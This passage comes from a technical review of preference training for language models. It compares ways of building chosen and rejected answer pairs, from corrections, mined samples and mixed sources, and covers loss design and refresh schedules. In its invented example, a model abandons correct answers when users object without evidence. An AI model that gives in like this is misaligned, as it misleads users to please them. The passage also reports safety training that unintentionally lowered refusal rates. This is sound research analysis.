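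The gain on Llama may have been small partly because few of its training pairs came from corrections. If PACE found about as many mined pairs as two-sample mining did, corrections supplied roughly 950 of its 6,197 pairs on Llama, or 15%, compared with about two-thirds for the two Qwen models. Llama, the weakest of the three, had the most failures to correct but apparently produced few corrections that passed the check.

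On the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the best method depended on whether the model reasoned at length before answering. Without long reasoning, 16-sample mining reached 36.3, PACE 34.1 and two-sample mining 33.7. With it, PACE reached 40.6, 16-sample mining 39.9 and two-sample mining 37.6. PACE's three-point gain over two-sample mining is larger than any in the table, though it comes from a single round of training.

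Rao and colleagues also removed parts of PACE one at a time on Llama, where the full method scored 22.2:

- Without the check on reasoning, the score was 21.0.
- When the model saw the true answer but not its own failed attempt, the score was 18.0.
- With randomly chosen rejected answers, it was 19.8.
- With supervised training on the corrections alone, and no rejected answers, it was 11.0, well below the untrained model.

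The first two results are worse than the 21.7 from two-sample mining, which uses no corrections, so bad corrections can evidently be worse than none. The failed attempt also seems to help the model write a better solution, besides providing something to reject. It is less clear why leaving out the attempt makes the result as much as 4.2 points worse, given how few of the pairs were corrections.

The check matters more when the answer key is unreliable. In another test on Llama, the researchers replaced 20% of the true answers with "0". Sixteen-sample mining found a solution ending in "0" for 28.1% of the samples in their diagnostic, compared with 4.3% for two-sample mining. PACE prompts the model to reach the false answer, yet its rate was only 4.9%, so the check seems to have removed most of the resulting nonsensical solutions. After four rounds, PACE scored 20.4, 16-sample mining 19.1 and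 two-sample mining 12.7.

### A stronger model as the editor

PACE needs an answer key, which most requests to a language model don't have. A stronger model can revise answers of any kind. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions). Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 Turbo revised each answer to make it clearer, more accurate and more engaging while changing as little as possible. The revision became the chosen answer and the original the rejected one.

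A light edit helps because DPO and similar losses train the model on any difference between the two answers. If the chosen answer is more accurate but also longer, more formal and differently organised, the model may learn those other traits instead of accuracy.

In practice, GPT-4 Turbo's edits were not that light. In the printed example, Llama had miscounted the Parisian restaurants in a table, giving two instead of three. The revision corrected the number but also added an unrequested remark about Paris as a culinary capital. Across the dataset, the two answers in a CLAIR pair shared 43% of their distinct tokens on average, compared with 39% for two separate Llama answers to the same prompt.

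CLAIR also had GPT-4 Turbo revise every answer without checking whether it contained a mistake, and used every revision without checking whether it was an improvement. Some of the answers treated as errors must have been good already, and GPT-4 Turbo only polished them.

The study is still valuable because it compares CLAIR with three other datasets built on the same prompts. The judged on-policy dataset contains pairs of Llama answers ranked by GPT-4 Turbo, so these are mined pairs. The judged off-policy dataset contains pairs of answers from other models and uses the rankings already in UltraFeedback. The "stronger preferred" dataset contains rejected answers from Llama and chosen answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch, so these are mixed-source pairs.

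D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama on each dataset with several losses and tested it on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Before this training, Llama scored 41.45 on the June 2024 version and 40.5 on the August version. The table shows the largest gain, in points, by any checkpoint.

| Dataset | DPO, June | DPO, August | Best loss, June | Best loss, August |
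|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR (corrected) | +0.55 | +5.05 | +7.65 | +5.95 |
| Judged on-policy (mined) | +4.00 | +5.20 | +4.65 | +5.35 |
| Judged off-policy | +1.10 | +4.30 | +2.70 | +4.80 |
| Stronger preferred (mixed-source) | −5.00 | −3.10 | +2.45 | +5.05 |

The clearest comparison is between the first and last rows. In both, Llama wrote the rejected answers and the stronger GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen ones, but with DPO the corrected pairs did better by 5.55 points on one version of the test and 8.15 on the other. Having GPT-4 Turbo start from Llama's answer made a large difference, even though its edits were fairly heavy.

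Whether corrected pairs beat mined ones is less certain. With DPO, mined pairs did much better than corrected ones in June and equally well in August. CLAIR's gain of 7.65 points required an anchored loss, which explicitly raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. On AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, the best gain was 7.63 points for mined pairs and 5.08 for CLAIR. All the figures in the table are somewhat inflated because each is the best of 18 checkpoints, picked by their scores on the test itself. The average DPO checkpoint trained on CLAIR scored 1.68 points below the original model in June.

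### Training the model to improve its own answers

If a stronger model writes the revisions, the developer has to pay for one on every prompt. The chosen answers are also off-policy, so they may contain things that the smaller model would rarely write. *SGPO* (Self-Generated Preference Optimization; Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2025) uses the stronger model only at the start, to teach the policy how to revise. The policy then both writes answers and improves them, depending on the prompt, whereas an earlier method, SynPO, used a separate model as the improver.

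The training data for the improver came from about 7,000 prompts. The policy answered each prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo received that answer along with a good reference answer. It was instructed to improve the policy's answer with few edits, without making it better than the reference. When GPT-4 Turbo later judged a sample of the revisions, it preferred them to the policy's answers about 87% of the time and to the reference answers about half the time or slightly less.

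Lee and colleagues added answers that GPT-4 Turbo had written without seeing the policy's attempt. They then removed any target text whose probability under the policy was unusually low or high, which left between 11,500 and 13,100 examples, depending on the model. They trained the policy to turn its own first answer into the better one. They withheld the reference during this stage because the policy might have learned to copy it.

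After that, the trained model wrote the corrections instead of GPT-4 Turbo. It answered about 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts and revised each answer, this time with access to a reference answer. The revision became the chosen answer, the first attempt became the rejected one, and the model trained on these pairs with DPO. The references were UltraFeedback's chosen answers, so GPT-4's earlier scores still influenced the data, although SGPO did not use those scores as preference labels.

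Qwen2.5-7B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 25.2% after SGPO and 9.2% after DPO on the original UltraFeedback pairs. For Llama-3-8B, the rates were 20.6% and 14.3%. SGPO had an advantage in these comparisons because its training drew on GPT-4 Turbo's revisions and answers, which the DPO models were not trained on.

A more informative test on Llama kept the rejected answers the same and changed only the chosen ones. The length-corrected win rate was 15.0% when the chosen answer was the reference answer, which makes a mixed-source pair, and 20.6% when it was the model's own revision. This agrees with the CLAIR result that a revision of the model's answer works better than an independently written one, and here the revising model was no stronger than the policy.

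The evidence for using a single model is mixed. On Qwen2.5-7B, two variants with a separate improver scored lower than the single model, at 6.6% and 11.6%. But separating the models also meant that the policy never trained on GPT-4 Turbo's text, which alone could explain much of the gap. On the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, four versions with shared or separate models and different improver data all scored between 2.9% and 3.5%, too close to show much about the effect of either choice.

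SGPO also shows that a corrector's extra information can come from training instead of the prompt. When Lee and colleagues withheld the reference answer from Qwen2.5-7B at the revision stage, the final win rate fell only from 25.2% to 24.1%. The untrained initial policy gained less from the references than the trained improver did. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the improver's revisions 66.8% of the time when both models had the same references.

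SGPO filters the examples that teach the model to revise, but it does not check the revisions the model then produces and assumes that each one is an improvement. The printed examples suggest that this assumption does not always hold. One revision correctly changes the answer to a question about proper nouns from "True" to "False". But in another example, the user asks for answers of at most 200 words, and the revised reply begins by repeating that instruction word for word.

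### Human editors

People can correct answers when there is no answer key and a stronger model might also get them wrong, but they are slow and expensive. For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta had annotators choose the better of two answers, which they could then improve by editing it themselves or prompting the model to revise it. Some prompts therefore had three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

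The annotators edited the answer that had already won, rather than correcting a failure. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues note that this process seems designed to widen differences in quality, not to create pairs with small, controlled differences. However, editing can make the top answer better than anything the model produced, which is impossible when annotators only choose between samples.

*SURE* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate process for making Korean-language models safer. In each of three cycles, the current model gives at least two answers to prompts designed to draw out harmful replies or unqualified medical, legal and financial advice. Crowdworkers discard answers that are irrelevant or too poor to assess, correct or delete incorrect statements in the rest, and then score each remaining answer for safety from 0 to 4.

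Workers score answers using a template, which reduces disagreement between them. A reply to a harmful request must refuse and give a reason, while a reply to a request for professional advice must decline and recommend an expert. Each required element is worth one point. An answer with both gets another point for including neutral information and another for a word of caution.

In SURE, a language model writes additional answers aimed at a particular score, and crowdworkers edit those that miss it. SURE then pairs any two answers to the same prompt that have different scores. An edited answer can therefore be either the preferred or the rejected answer in a pair, and the other answer may not be the text that the worker edited. Many of the pairs are more like two scored samples than an error and its correction.

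After three cycles of supervised training and DPO, the average score on two safety tests rose by 6.7 points for KULLM3-10.7B, 8.3 for Qwen-2-7B and 10.6 for Llama-3-8B. In a human evaluation of 40 answers per model, Llama's average safety score rose from 1.35 to 3.45. Han and colleagues did not train a model on the same answers without the human edits, so it is unknown how much the editing contributed.

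The human evaluation also scored answers against the template that had shaped the training data. A model that refused every request and gave a reason would score at least 2 on every harmful prompt, and one that also added a general fact and a warning would get full marks.

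## How the loss uses an error and its correction

Training on a good correction does not guarantee that the model will learn to write it. The DPO loss depends only on how much training has raised the probability of the correction relative to that of the error, and some ways of raising this ratio make the model worse.

### The gradient and its weight

Write r(y) = β log ρ(y) for the implicit reward of an answer, and let the *margin* m be the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The loss on a single pair is then −log σ(m). Its derivative with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)), which equals −σ(−m). The reference model is frozen, so only the policy contributes to the derivative of m. Multiplying the two derivatives gives the gradient for one pair:

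$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big].$$

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, so each step pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down with equal strength. The factor σ(−m), which sets that strength, starts at 0.5, approaches 1 if the policy moves the wrong way on a pair, and approaches 0 once the margin is large. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this factor, training could make the model's output degenerate.

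Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the correction's log-probability by 2 and lowered the error's by 3. The correction is now about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and the error is about a twentieth as likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, the loss is about 0.474, and the weight is about 0.378.

Suppose instead that both log-probabilities have fallen, the correction's by 2 and the error's by 7. The margin is again 0.1 × (−2 + 7) = 0.5, so the loss and the weight are the same, but the correction is only about a seventh as likely as it was before training.

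### When both answers become less likely

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this second outcome *likelihood displacement*. The chosen answers become less likely on average even though the loss falls. Since probabilities sum to one, other answers must become more likely. Those answers may be harmless paraphrases of the chosen one, but they can also mean the opposite.

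Razin and colleagues found that training a model to prefer one answer to another can make the preferred answer less likely and its opposite more likely. They used one prompt per run and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" when asked whether it agreed with a statement, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the words that gained. Pairs with opposite meanings did less harm. When Llama was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the words that gained most were other spellings of "yes".

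The explanation lies in how a model scores words. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector h, and gives each token z a score equal to the inner product of h with that token's own vector, W_z. A DPO step on a one-token pair moves h in the direction W_w − W_l, the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Up to a term that is the same for every other token, the log-probability of z then changes in proportion to

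$$\langle W_z,\; W_w - W_l \rangle.$$

If "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, the subtraction removes most of what they share, including their negative meaning. The difference may point towards "Yes".

With longer answers, the hidden vectors matter too. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and H_l the same sum for the rejected answer. Razin and colleagues define the *centered hidden embedding similarity*, or CHES score, as

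$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2,$$

and their theory predicts more displacement when the score is higher. To test this, they took 512 pairs at each of five levels of the score and trained a model on each group separately. In every model they tried, the chosen answers lost more probability the higher the score was, and gained probability when the score was low. The number of edits needed to turn one text into the other did not predict displacement.

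In one safety training experiment, the effect made models refuse unsafe requests less often, the opposite of the goal. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers from a model to each unsafe request and marked refusals as better than answers that complied. The models already refused most of the requests, so in over 70% of pairs both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose the better one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, although no pair had a compliant answer marked as better than a refusal.

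Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall and made the models refuse more often than before. Adding a supervised term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer also prevented the fall, but increased refusals less.

### Why a small correction can still be a good one

These results seem to contradict D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' argument for light editing. If similar answers cause displacement, the lightest corrections might do the most damage.

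The effect of a pair probably depends on which features its two answers share. When both answers are refusals, they share the behaviour the developer wants, and the subtraction cancels it. In a good corrected pair, the answers share the topic, layout and tone but differ in the mistake. For example, the "musician" and "poet" replies about Brendan Canty differ in the claim that training should change. A light correction should therefore help if it changes something important, but may do harm if it only rewords an already acceptable answer.

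This account is an inference from the two studies, neither of which computed CHES scores for corrected pairs. Text overlap would be a poor substitute for those scores because it did not predict displacement. Length may also matter. Razin and colleagues noticed that the rejected answer was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs, which suggests some caution with corrections that mostly delete text, since these also leave the rejected answer longer.

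### Anchored losses

A developer can also change the loss so that it controls each answer's probability, and not only the gap between them. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose two such losses under the name *anchored preference optimisation* (APO). With r_w and r_l for the rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

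APO-zero is designed to raise the probability of the chosen answer and lower that of the rejected one. It suits chosen answers that are better than what the model usually writes. APO-down is designed to lower both probabilities, the rejected answer's more, and suits a model that usually writes better answers than the chosen ones. If a model usually writes answers worth 9 out of 10, raising the probability of a chosen answer worth 8 would make it worse, even if the rejected answer is worth only 6. This situation is common. In UltraFeedback, for example, about 80% of the chosen answers came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

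At the first training step, when both rewards are zero, APO-zero pushes in the same direction as DPO. They differ later because DPO always gives both answers the same weight, while APO-zero weights each answer by σ(r)(1 − σ(r)), which shrinks as that answer's reward r moves away from zero. If the rewards have fallen to −1 for the chosen answer and −4 for the rejected one, APO-zero pushes the chosen answer up about 11 times as strongly as it pushes the rejected one down. APO-zero therefore tends to reverse displacement once it has gone far enough.

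The results mostly followed these predictions. CLAIR's best results on MixEval-Hard came from APO-zero. On the same corrected pairs, APO-down made Llama worse even at its best checkpoints, by 1.05 points on the June version and 1.20 on the August one, evidently because it lowers the probability of good corrections. On UltraFeedback's older answers from other models, APO-down did best. DPO behaved like APO-zero early in training and like APO-down afterwards, which may explain why training on the corrected pairs with DPO improved the June score so little.

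Even with anchoring, training on the study's mixed-source pairs made Llama worse: APO-zero lowered its score by 1.70 points in June and 4.85 in August. Ordinary supervised training on the chosen answers alone gave the best results on these pairs. When two answers differ in many irrelevant ways, it may be better not to contrast them.

### Pairs with nearly equal ratings

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, reach a related conclusion about pairs in which one answer is barely better than the other. Here "margin" means the difference between a judging model's ratings of the two answers, not the margin m in the loss. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by this rating gap and trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each. DPO worked best on pairs with the largest gaps and worst on those with the smallest.

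Developers often discard pairs with small gaps. Pang and colleagues keep them in a method called MixDPO, which first runs DPO on the other pairs, from the largest gap to the smallest, and then runs supervised training on only the chosen answers from the small-gap pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.4% with MixDPO and 9.4% with DPO. But on Arena-Hard, another set of difficult requests, MixDPO won 16.6% of comparisons and DPO won 20.4%. MixDPO's results also depend heavily on how many pairs get supervised training. The best result used it for roughly the tenth of pairs with the smallest gaps. With about half the dataset, the length-controlled win rate fell to 3.8%, about where the model had started.

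The rating gap between two responses is a separate measure from the size of the edit. Changing one digit can turn a wrong solution into a right one, and two unrelated essays can earn the same rating. The pairs were also off-policy, and neither response was a correction of the other. These results are therefore a reason to remove corrections that improve little, such as those that polish an answer with no real fault, but they are not evidence against light corrections.

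### When the model would almost never write the correction

A correction can also be too far from what the model would write. DPO's ideal policy only rescales the reference model's probabilities, so an answer with zero probability would stay at zero. Language models never assign exactly zero, but a correction's probability can be so small that even a huge relative increase makes no practical difference.

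Suppose the reference model gives an expert's correction a log-probability of −200, and training raises this to −150 while leaving the rejected answer's log-probability unchanged. With β at 0.1, the margin is now 5 and the pair's weight in the gradient has dropped to 0.007. DPO has almost stopped training on the pair, but the model is still extremely unlikely to produce the correction. This is a problem when the correction contains several words or phrases to which the model assigns very low probability in context. A low total probability alone is not a problem, because any long answer has one, even an answer the model writes itself.

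To handle data from another source, Rafailov and colleagues had already suggested fine-tuning the model on the chosen answers first and using the result as the reference model. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, tested this idea on corrections to the output of LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images and often describes objects that aren't there. The model answered 4,800 prompts, and GPT-4V, a stronger model that could see the images, rewrote the false sentences with as few changes as possible.

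Yang and colleagues first gave LLaVA supervised training on these revisions and on a reference answer to each prompt. They then ran preference training on the resulting model, with LLaVA's original answer as the rejected one. The chosen answer was the revision in one set of pairs and the reference answer in another, so the method combines corrected and mixed-source pairs. The loss also included a term that anchors the chosen answers and another that penalises ignoring the image. The table shows the percentage of image descriptions in the AMBER test that contained a hallucination.

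| Model | Before training | Supervised training only | Preference training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.7 | 23.2 | 22.6 | 11.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.8 | 21.4 | 27.5 | 12.8 |

Neither step alone worked nearly as well as the combination. Yang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to each of 200 heavily revised answers. Without the supervised step, preference training hardly changed those probabilities but still cut the smaller model's hallucination rate by about a third, so it probably worked more by discouraging the errors than by teaching the corrections. This result weakens the claim that DPO can't learn from off-policy corrections, though DPO clearly learned much less from them.

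Some of the improvement came from saying less, as the smaller model went from mentioning 51.6% of the objects in an image to 47.9%. The anchoring term mainly helped fluency. Without it, 6.7% of the smaller model's descriptions got stuck repeating themselves, compared with 0.6% with it.

Another method, RLAIF-V, used 16,000 mined pairs and reached a hallucination rate of 16.2% on AMBER with the smaller model. But on MMHal-Bench it did better than training on corrections, at 38% compared with 45%. The two methods used different judges and amounts of data, so these results don't cleanly compare mining with correction.

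### When the model learns style instead of facts

Mixed-source pairs can teach the model another writer's style along with the right answer. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) shows how much harm this can do when many of the supposed errors aren't errors. Yamamoto and Kawahara first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on synthetic text about 265 articles, many of them stories, from the QuALITY reading test. They then built 52,582 mixed-source pairs to help the model recall what it had learned. In each pair, the chosen answer was a reference answer based on the article, and the rejected answer was the model's own.

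A judging model classified only about a third of the rejected answers as factually wrong. The rest were right but differed from the reference answer in length, format and wording. On those pairs, DPO taught the model a new style and made its own correct answers less likely. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions, without access to the articles, was 56.2% before preference training and at most 52.8% after DPO with its original settings.

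The obvious fix is to keep only the pairs with a real error, but that brought accuracy to just 56.5%. The remaining pairs still differed in style as well as in fact, so they still taught the model to change its style. Yamamoto and Kawahara instead keep the pairs without a real error and reverse them, so that the model's correct answer becomes the chosen one. If a fraction p of pairs contain a real error, and style pulls equally on every pair, the two pulls cancel when each reversed pair has a weight w such that

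$$p - w(1-p) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

When p is one-third, each reversed pair gets half the weight of a normal pair. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if the style difference is the same in every pair.

This method reached 59.2% at its best checkpoint and averaged 58.6% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points. It beat DPO by 1.5 to 3.8 points at all three learning rates tested. Correcting for length alone reached 57.3%, so length was only part of the difference in style.

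The effect was larger on AToKE, which tests whether a model gives the old or the new version of a changed fact, depending on the period in question. Only 14.8% of the rejected answers were wrong. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.885 before preference training, 0.738 after DPO and 0.982 with the reversed pairs, although these figures come from a single run.

Corrected pairs should suffer less from this problem if the correction keeps the original answer's style, but Yamamoto and Kawahara did not test any such pairs. Their results show that it is important to confirm an answer is wrong before rejecting it, and that a correct label is not enough when every chosen answer comes from a different writer.

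### Pairing only the step that went wrong

Another way to remove irrelevant differences is to narrow the comparison to the mistake itself. Suppose an error and its correction begin with exactly the same text p and then continue as a_l and a_w. The probability of each answer is the probability of p times that of its continuation, so the shared part cancels:

$$\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l) = \log \rho(a_w \mid p) - \log \rho(a_l \mid p).$$

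When an error and its correction share the same text up to the error, DPO trains only on what follows the first difference. Two separately sampled solutions rarely share more than a few opening words, so if one goes wrong at the fourth step, DPO also lowers the probability of the three correct steps before it.

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, avoid this by comparing single steps of a mathematical solution. Let s_w and s_l be a correct and an incorrect version of step k, and let c stand for the problem together with the correct steps before it. The loss is

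$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_w \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_w \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_l \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_l \mid c)}\right)\right].$$

In one example, the model had to find the smallest positive number x for which x + 4609 leaves the same remainder as 2104 when divided by 12. It correctly calculated 2104 − 4609 = −2505. At step 4, it added 12 × 210 and got 30 instead of 15, and it ended with the wrong answer, 6. The preferred version of step 4 divides −2505 by 12, finds a remainder of −9, and adds 12 to get the correct answer, 3.

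To build such pairs, Lai and colleagues collected solutions with wrong final answers and had a person or GPT-4 find the first faulty step. The model then generated several continuations from the last correct step. Lai and colleagues kept the continuations that reached the right answer and used the first step of one as the chosen step, after checking for steps that were wrong even though the final answer was right. Both versions of the step are therefore samples from the model, which makes them mined pairs at the level of a step, although the chosen step replaces a particular mistake.

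Training on about 10,000 pairs raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned Qwen2-72B on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 61.7% to 64.7%. The 7-billion-parameter version gained only one point, from 54.8% to 55.8%. Lai and colleagues also tried chosen steps written by people or GPT-4, and found that the model's own steps worked better. Much like Yang and colleagues, they argue that the model assigns outside text a low probability and that DPO's gradient fades before the model has learned to write it. Resuming from the last correct step gives a correction written by the model itself, but only if the model can sometimes get the next step right.

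Step-DPO also ignores everything after the first mistake and needs a person or GPT-4 to find that mistake. *Full-Step-DPO*, by Xu, Mao and colleagues, instead uses a reward model to score every step, and trains on all the steps. *GPO* (2025) analyses pairs of continuations that the reference model sampled from the same partial solution, ranked by how much each improves the expected result. Its DPO-based method beat ordinary DPO on all seven reported scores, by 1 to 7 points.

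Some methods for agents, which carry out tasks over many actions, use true corrections at this level. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes one, CausalFlow, which changes individual steps of a failed run to find the one that caused the failure, then pairs that step with a validated replacement.

Training can also weight some parts of an answer more than others without splitting it. *GAW-PO* (2026) gives each token of the rejected answer a weight between 0 and 1, reducing the penalty on tokens where it would probably interfere with the preferred behaviour. Yang and colleagues weighted whole sentences by GPT-4V's rating of how wrong they were and by whether the model had misread the image. Removing both sets of weights raised hallucination rates on AMBER by only 1.0 point for the smaller LLaVA model and 1.8 for the larger one, far less than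 leaving out the supervised step did.

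## Keeping the pairs matched to the model's current errors

Successful training makes its own data obsolete, because the model stops making some of the recorded mistakes and starts making new ones.

### How pairs go out of date

Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from abandoning correct answers under pressure, as in the Brendan Canty example. In each round, the developer runs 1,000 conversations in which the user objects without evidence and another 1,000 in which the user gives good evidence that the model is wrong. The developer then trains the model on corrections of its failures before the next round.

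| Failures (invented counts) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to an objection without evidence | 400 | 150 | 60 |
| Of these, also gave in during round 1 | – | 120 | 30 |
| Rejects an objection with good evidence | 20 | 90 | 120 |

About 95% of the pairs from round 1 train the model not to give in. By round 3, it still gives in on only 30 of the original 400 conversations, and two-thirds of its failures come from keeping its position when it should change it. More training on the round 1 pairs would probably make this more common mistake worse.

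DPO gives less weight to pairs that the model has already learned, but the weight falls slowly. Suppose the model initially gave a bad reply with probability 0.4 and a good one with probability 0.6, and training has changed these to 0.04 and 0.96. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (log 1.6 + log 10), or about 0.28. The pair's weight in the gradient has then fallen only from 0.5 to 0.43, even though the model has nearly stopped making the error.

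*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of mismatch. One exists from the start if another model wrote the answers, and the other develops gradually as training changes the policy. Sampling answers from the policy just before training removes only the first.

The timing of that sampling matters when training has several stages. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training and then model merging, which combines the weights of several models. Errors collected before fine-tuning may be ones the model no longer makes when preference training starts, and merging may change its errors again.

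### Four schedules for replacing pairs

The main schedules are versions of one algorithm. They differ in s, the number of updates between refreshes.

1. Copy the current policy to a *generator*, the copy of the model that writes the answers.
2. Have the generator answer a batch of prompts.
3. Label the answers, correct the failures if the method uses corrections, and form the pairs.
4. Update the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss.
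5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the policy has had s updates, then return to step 1.

| Schedule | Sampling and labelling | Reference model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One batch before training (s = ∞) | Once, with the starting model | Usually fixed | Lowest, since the developer pays for each label or correction once and can reuse the pair |
| Each round (iterative DPO) | Once per round, often for thousands of prompts | Fixed, or replaced at the start of each round | A full set of new answers, labels and corrections per round |
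| Every few steps (semi-online DPO) | For every batch, with a generator up to s updates old | Fixed, or replaced at each refresh | Many new answers, but sampling can run alongside training |
| Every step (online DPO, s = 1) | For every batch, with the current policy | Fixed, or replaced as training proceeds | Many new answers, and each update has to wait for them |

Replacing the reference model resets every implicit reward to zero. β then limits only the distance from the new reference, so the policy can move much further from where it started.

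Labelling and correcting answers can take more money or time than sampling them. *SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of GPT-4's labels for one earlier method at $34,000. Guo and colleagues needed about 256,000 samples before their model's behaviour visibly changed. Correcting that many answers by hand, at one minute each, would take more than 4,000 hours. Refreshing the pairs often therefore requires an automatic corrector, while human corrections are more practical in a few large rounds.

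### What fresher pairs achieve

In early 2024, Guo and colleagues tested the most frequent schedule, which makes new pairs at every training step. The small model PaLM 2-XS wrote two answers to each prompt, and the much larger PaLM 2-L chose the better one. These were mined pairs, though the worse answer did not have to contain an error. For comparison, the researchers also trained PaLM 2-XS with DPO on human preferences collected in advance.

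Human raters preferred summaries from the model trained on fresh pairs 63.7% of the time and those from the model trained on old pairs 7.7% of the time, with ties making up the rest. The figures were 58.6% and 20.2% on a test of helpfulness, and 60.3% and 3.8% on a test of harmlessness. On summaries, the model trained on old pairs improved at first but got sharply worse after about 3,500 steps.

This comparison changed the labels as well as the answers. The old answers had human labels, while a language model labelled the fresh ones, and the result depended heavily on which model did the labelling. When Gemini Pro compared the two models' summaries, the model trained on fresh pairs won 82.1% of the time if PaLM 2-L had labelled them, 46.7% if the smaller PaLM 2-S had, and 35.8% if the labeller was the same size as the policy.

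Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, give better evidence on gradual mismatch. Even in their offline runs, the answers came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model to be trained, so there was no initial mismatch. They mined all their pairs from these answers. For mathematics, they paired a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. For general requests, they scored several answers with a reward model and paired the best with the worst.

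The table gives accuracy on two mathematics tests and scores on two tests of general requests, AlpacaEval 2 (judged by GPT-4 and corrected for answer length) and Arena-Hard (judged by GPT-4o). The last row shows GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

| Refresh schedule | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
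|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO, never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, every 5 updates | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, every update | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, refreshing the generator helped, but refreshing it every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it at every update. With batches of 64, the model could train on up to 6,400 pairs between refreshes.

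General requests seem to need more frequent refreshes. Refreshing every 10 updates left the Arena-Hard score 7.4 points below the fully online run's, though the gap was less than two points with a second judge. Lanchantin and colleagues found refreshing every 100 updates too unstable for this task. They used only 1,000 prompts in batches of 32, so at that interval the model would have gone through all of them about three times between refreshes.

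The mathematics results also don't cleanly isolate the effect of fresh data, because the offline run kept its reference model fixed while the refreshed DPO runs updated theirs. When Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference fixed in an online mathematics run, the answers became extremely short and less accurate. In the runs on general requests, every schedule used a fixed reference, so the large gains there are better evidence that fresh answers help.

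Neither study refreshed pairs of errors and corrections. These pairs probably become outdated too, because the model's errors change as it trains, but a developer can't assume that the same refresh intervals will work for them.

### Choosing prompts that expose current errors

Sampling new answers to the same prompts can still miss a model's new errors if those prompts don't elicit them. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama only on general requests, with fresh pairs at every update, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. More resampling could not have corrected this, because the training prompts weren't designed to test mathematics. A model trained on both general and mathematical prompts reached 57.3%.

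Rao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Sampling that Adapts*, choose prompts according to the model's current weaknesses. Their method, SAI-DPO, starts with 400,000 mathematics problems. Another model tags each problem with the knowledge it requires, and a clustering algorithm uses the tags to sort the problems into 150 topics. Each round then has four steps:

1. The current model attempts a 1% sample of the problems eight times each.
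2. SAI-DPO drops problems that the model always or never solves, and counts the hardest half of the rest as errors.
3. It selects new training problems, favouring topics with many errors and harder problems within them.
4. The model answers the selected problems, and SAI-DPO pairs a right answer with a wrong one for DPO.

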